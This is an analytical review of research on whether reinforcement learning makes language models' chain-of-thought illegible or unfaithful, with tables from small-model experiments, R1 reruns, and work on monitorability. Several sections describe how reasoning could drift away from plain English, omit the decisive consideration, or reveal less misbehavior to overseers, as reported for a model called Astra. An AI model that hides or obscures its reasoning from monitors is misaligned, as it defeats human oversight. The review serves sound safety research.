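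But the proof depends on answers rather than wording. The best policy puts all its probability on one answer to each prompt. People sometimes give other answers, so the best policy is infinitely far from human behavior. Suppose people solve a problem 60% of the time, and a policy writes the same solutions they do but produces the successful ones more often. Its drift is 0.3 at 90% accuracy, 1.2 at 99% and 2.1 at 99.9%. Drift rises without limit as errors disappear, even though a person could have written every transcript.

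Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the change can lie entirely in the answers, but they reply with the example of a task that people usually fail. They argue that if the policy kept people's reasoning and improved only its answers, wrong arguments would precede right conclusions, so the words must have changed their meaning. But the policy could instead imitate people's rare successes. If people succeed 1% of the time, a policy that imitates those successes 99% of the time has a drift of 4.5 and is perfectly legible. The policy must write something new only if nobody has ever written a correct solution, and even then the new argument can be in plain English.

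They also cite DeepSeek's language reward as evidence for the theorem. The loss was slight in coding and negligible in mathematics, which is weak support, and the theorem doesn't predict how large the loss should be. They have not yet tested the theorem experimentally.

### Thirty runs on school mathematics

Their experiments address a narrower hypothesis, that legibility suffers when a model has to discover a new way of solving problems. If the starting model can already solve the task, training only needs to make its existing solutions more frequent. *RL's Razor* argues that reinforcement learning favors solutions close to the starting model, which suggests that the model would drift little in this case.

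Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, using either DAPO or supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. They used five seeds for each combination of model and method, for a total of 30 runs. To measure legibility, they cut each reasoning text off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small models, trained to follow instructions, saw the fragment without the problem and guessed which answer the policy had given. A guess counted as correct if it matched the policy's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

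In a second test, the other four runs of the same model and training method were the readers. The table gives the area under the curve of the difference in legibility, so a negative number means reinforcement learning produced less legible reasoning than supervised training.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training* | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
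| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to outside models | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| The same at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility to sister runs | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| The same at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

*Counting the first answer as well as the last, because the untrained models went on to invent further questions.

Llama and Gemma became harder to read than their supervised counterparts, but Qwen did not. The areas seem to be sums of the gaps at the cut points, since early fragments reveal too little for the average gap to be as large as 0.56. If so, Llama's −0.24 is an average gap of two or three percentage points.

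The sample texts are odd but readable. In a problem about dog grooming that costs $100 before a discount, Llama wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100" and then calculated the right price. Another text gives 2 − 25 as 23. Sullivan and Koller note that nothing in their runs is as illegible as some reasoning from frontier models.

They also checked whether the models used their reasoning. Replacing it with text of similar length from another problem made every model less likely to give its original answer, so the reasoning still affected the answer even though its wording had changed.

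The baseline in this comparison is supervised training on clear written solutions, which may have made reasoning more legible than it was at the start. The reinforcement-learning runs could therefore score lower than the baseline without having become less legible. The score also falls if a policy makes arithmetic mistakes that a reader wouldn't reproduce, or states the decisive step later. Comparing runs of similar accuracy only partly corrects for these problems.

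The evidence for a link with novelty comes from three models. Only Qwen could already do the task, and it also differs from Llama and Gemma in other ways. Low initial accuracy does not prove that Llama and Gemma learned something new. DAPO trains a model on its own successes, so both models must have solved some problems by chance during training, and DAPO may have only made those solutions more common.

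Qwen's result favors the view that unrewarded behavior stays roughly as it was. The results for Llama and Gemma favor drift, if their reasoning really moved away from its starting point. Those results are hard to explain as trading accurate wording for better calculation, because nothing suggests that calling a grooming bill the cost of a dog helped the model calculate.

Sullivan and Koller take the second test as evidence that each Llama or Gemma run drifted in its own direction, which would favor underspecification. Neutral drift also predicts this, and the seeds couldn't have given the runs different starting weights because all runs of a model began from the same pretrained network. But the runs may have had trouble reading one another's reasoning simply because it was hard for any reader. Supervised runs also had an advantage in reading one another's reasoning because they imitated the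 same solutions. A better test would compare how easily each run reads its own reasoning with how easily it reads that of other runs of the same model. Qwen's runs understood one another's reasoning better after reinforcement learning, which fits either stability or concentration on the same habits.

### A right answer beside the wrong reasoning

Legible reasoning can also contradict the answer. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) examines a model that reasons about an image, names an object and draws a box around it. The reward measured only how well the box overlapped the correct one. Training with 500 steps of reinforcement learning raised the share of correct boxes by 1.4 percentage points over 10,000 test cases. The share of cases with a correct box but the wrong object named also rose, from 4.01% to 4.98%.

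That is about 140 more correct boxes, and 97 more in which the stated object didn't match. Among correct boxes, the share of mismatches rose from 6.5% to 7.9%. A developer who watched the reward would have seen only improvement, which supports the view that errors go unnoticed when the scorer doesn't check for them. The rise is also slightly more than old habits would explain, because training that preserved the proportions among right answers to each prompt would leave each prompt's share of mismatches unchanged. However, the newly correct boxes may come from harder images, where the model was already confused about the object.

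### How common is illegible reasoning?

The best-known evidence from full-sized models is weaker than it first appeared. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared 14 models and found that DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters before giving a coherent final answer. The reasoning of Claude models was more legible.

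nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the R1 test with the same code, but with a different company running the model. The test used 100 difficult science questions with three attempts at each, and GPT-4o graded the reasoning, with higher scores for less legible text.

| | Original company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Scores of 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
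| Correct answers | 37% | 41% |

The same model was clearer and more accurate with the second company, so the first had probably set it up badly. In a reply to nostalgebraist, Jose agreed that some of the paper's conclusions lacked good evidence, but thought that the Qwen results might depend less on which company ran the model. The rerun covers only R1, not R1-Zero or QwQ, but it shows that a deployed model can produce gibberish for reasons other than its reward.

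Jose found that accuracy fell considerably when the illegible parts of the reasoning were removed. This may mean that the odd text helps the model, but the drop could also come from giving the model an input unlike those it met in training. Across 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, Jose found almost no overall correlation between legibility and correctness, although the correlation was higher or lower on individual questions. If there were a trade-off between legibility and accuracy, less legible attempts should be right more often. The lack of an overall pattern fits drift better, though the setup may have been faulty here too.

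A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* makes the same case about OpenAI's o3, which wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter argues that repeating a word is no more efficient than writing ordinary English, so o3 probably drifted because nothing encouraged it to keep a human style. GRPO-style training could produce this drift because it gives every token in a successful response the same credit. A meaningless word that happens to appear in several right answers therefore becomes more likely, along with the useful ones.

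### Should developers reward the reasoning?

Many safety researchers advise against rewarding good reasoning to prevent the drift that an answer-only reward may allow. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes risks either way. Older training methods relied on text that people had written or rated, whereas large-scale training on outcomes may no longer encourage legibility. But optimizing the reasoning directly might make it a less faithful account of how the model decides, a concern for which the paper cites Baker and colleagues (2025).

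A scorer that reads the reasoning can turn polish, which an answer-only reward ignores, into a proxy for good reasoning. Suppose two transcripts reach the same right answer. One is clumsy but faithful, and the other is polished but leaves out the consideration that decided the answer. An answer-only reward with an exact KL penalty preserves their relative odds. Adding a bonus of 0.2 for polish at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of the unfaithful transcript relative to the faithful one by e⁴, or about 55, so the reasoning would seem clearer to readers but tell them less about how the model reached its answer.

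Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't remove all pressure on it. For example, a model writes its reasoning and its final answer with the same weights, so a reward for polished answers may also change the style of the reasoning.

The objection is strongest against scorers that judge the content of the reasoning. A reward that counts Korean words gives a model no reason to leave out a consideration, since the model can state it in Korean. A model could still earn such a bonus with a very short reply in the right language, so one version in *Cross-lingual Collapse* requires a minimum length. The reported harm from language rewards is lower accuracy, which doesn't show whether the reasoning also became less faithful.

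Anchors don't need a scorer. A KL penalty keeps the whole transcript close to the starting model, whether or not that model's reasoning was faithful. In the guessing game, the penalty reduced performance only slightly, and people understood more. Another anchor mixes reward training with continued training on human text. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, a 2023 review of emergent communication, describes this as a way to regularize the language. But it doesn't guarantee that people will understand the messages better. When Lazaridou and colleagues gave the human captions ten times as much weight, the messages became more natural, but people's success went from 71% to 69%.

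Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose to reward informative reasoning instead of attractive reasoning. Their objective is the mutual information between the reasoning and the model's own output, which is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about that output:

I(z; y | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | x, z)

where H is entropy. If a model gives either of two answers equally often, reasoning that always reveals which one is coming carries one bit, and reasoning that reads the same in both cases carries none. The method needs no labels and no judge of the reasoning, so it avoids training the model to please a judge. They report that it made reasoning more informative in three models whose reasoning other training had degraded, and also in models with no such damage.

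This addresses faithfulness more directly than a readability bonus does, but it has two limits. Mutual information stays the same if a model replaces every word with a private code, so the formula doesn't protect legibility, though a readable anchor could make up for this. And if a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, H(y | x) is zero and no reasoning can earn any reward.

### Models that depend less on their reasoning

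By late 2026, the main concern had partly shifted from how models write their reasoning to how much they need to write it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two indirect signs of how useful reasoning text is to an overseer: how well a model performs without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Performance without reasoning improved with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a pretrained model predicts text. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. OpenAI calls both signs imperfect but expects reasoning to become less useful for oversight as models become more capable.

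The first of these changes weakens the only influence an answer-only reward has on the reasoning text. If a model needs its written steps, reasoning that leads nowhere lowers its reward. If it can find the answer without them, many more texts can precede the same right answer and earn the same reward. The model could then write legible reasoning that has little to do with its answer, and readability tests wouldn't detect the change.

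Other evidence supports this. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked frontier models for the UK AI Security Institute before the models were released. They report that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI states in its documentation for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that the model's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did of theirs.

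None of this isolates the effect of the reward, because these models differ in size, data and architecture as well as in reinforcement learning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) links performance without reasoning to better pretraining in particular. To the extent that pretraining is responsible, neither leaving the reasoning unrewarded nor adding a bonus for readable text can prevent the change.
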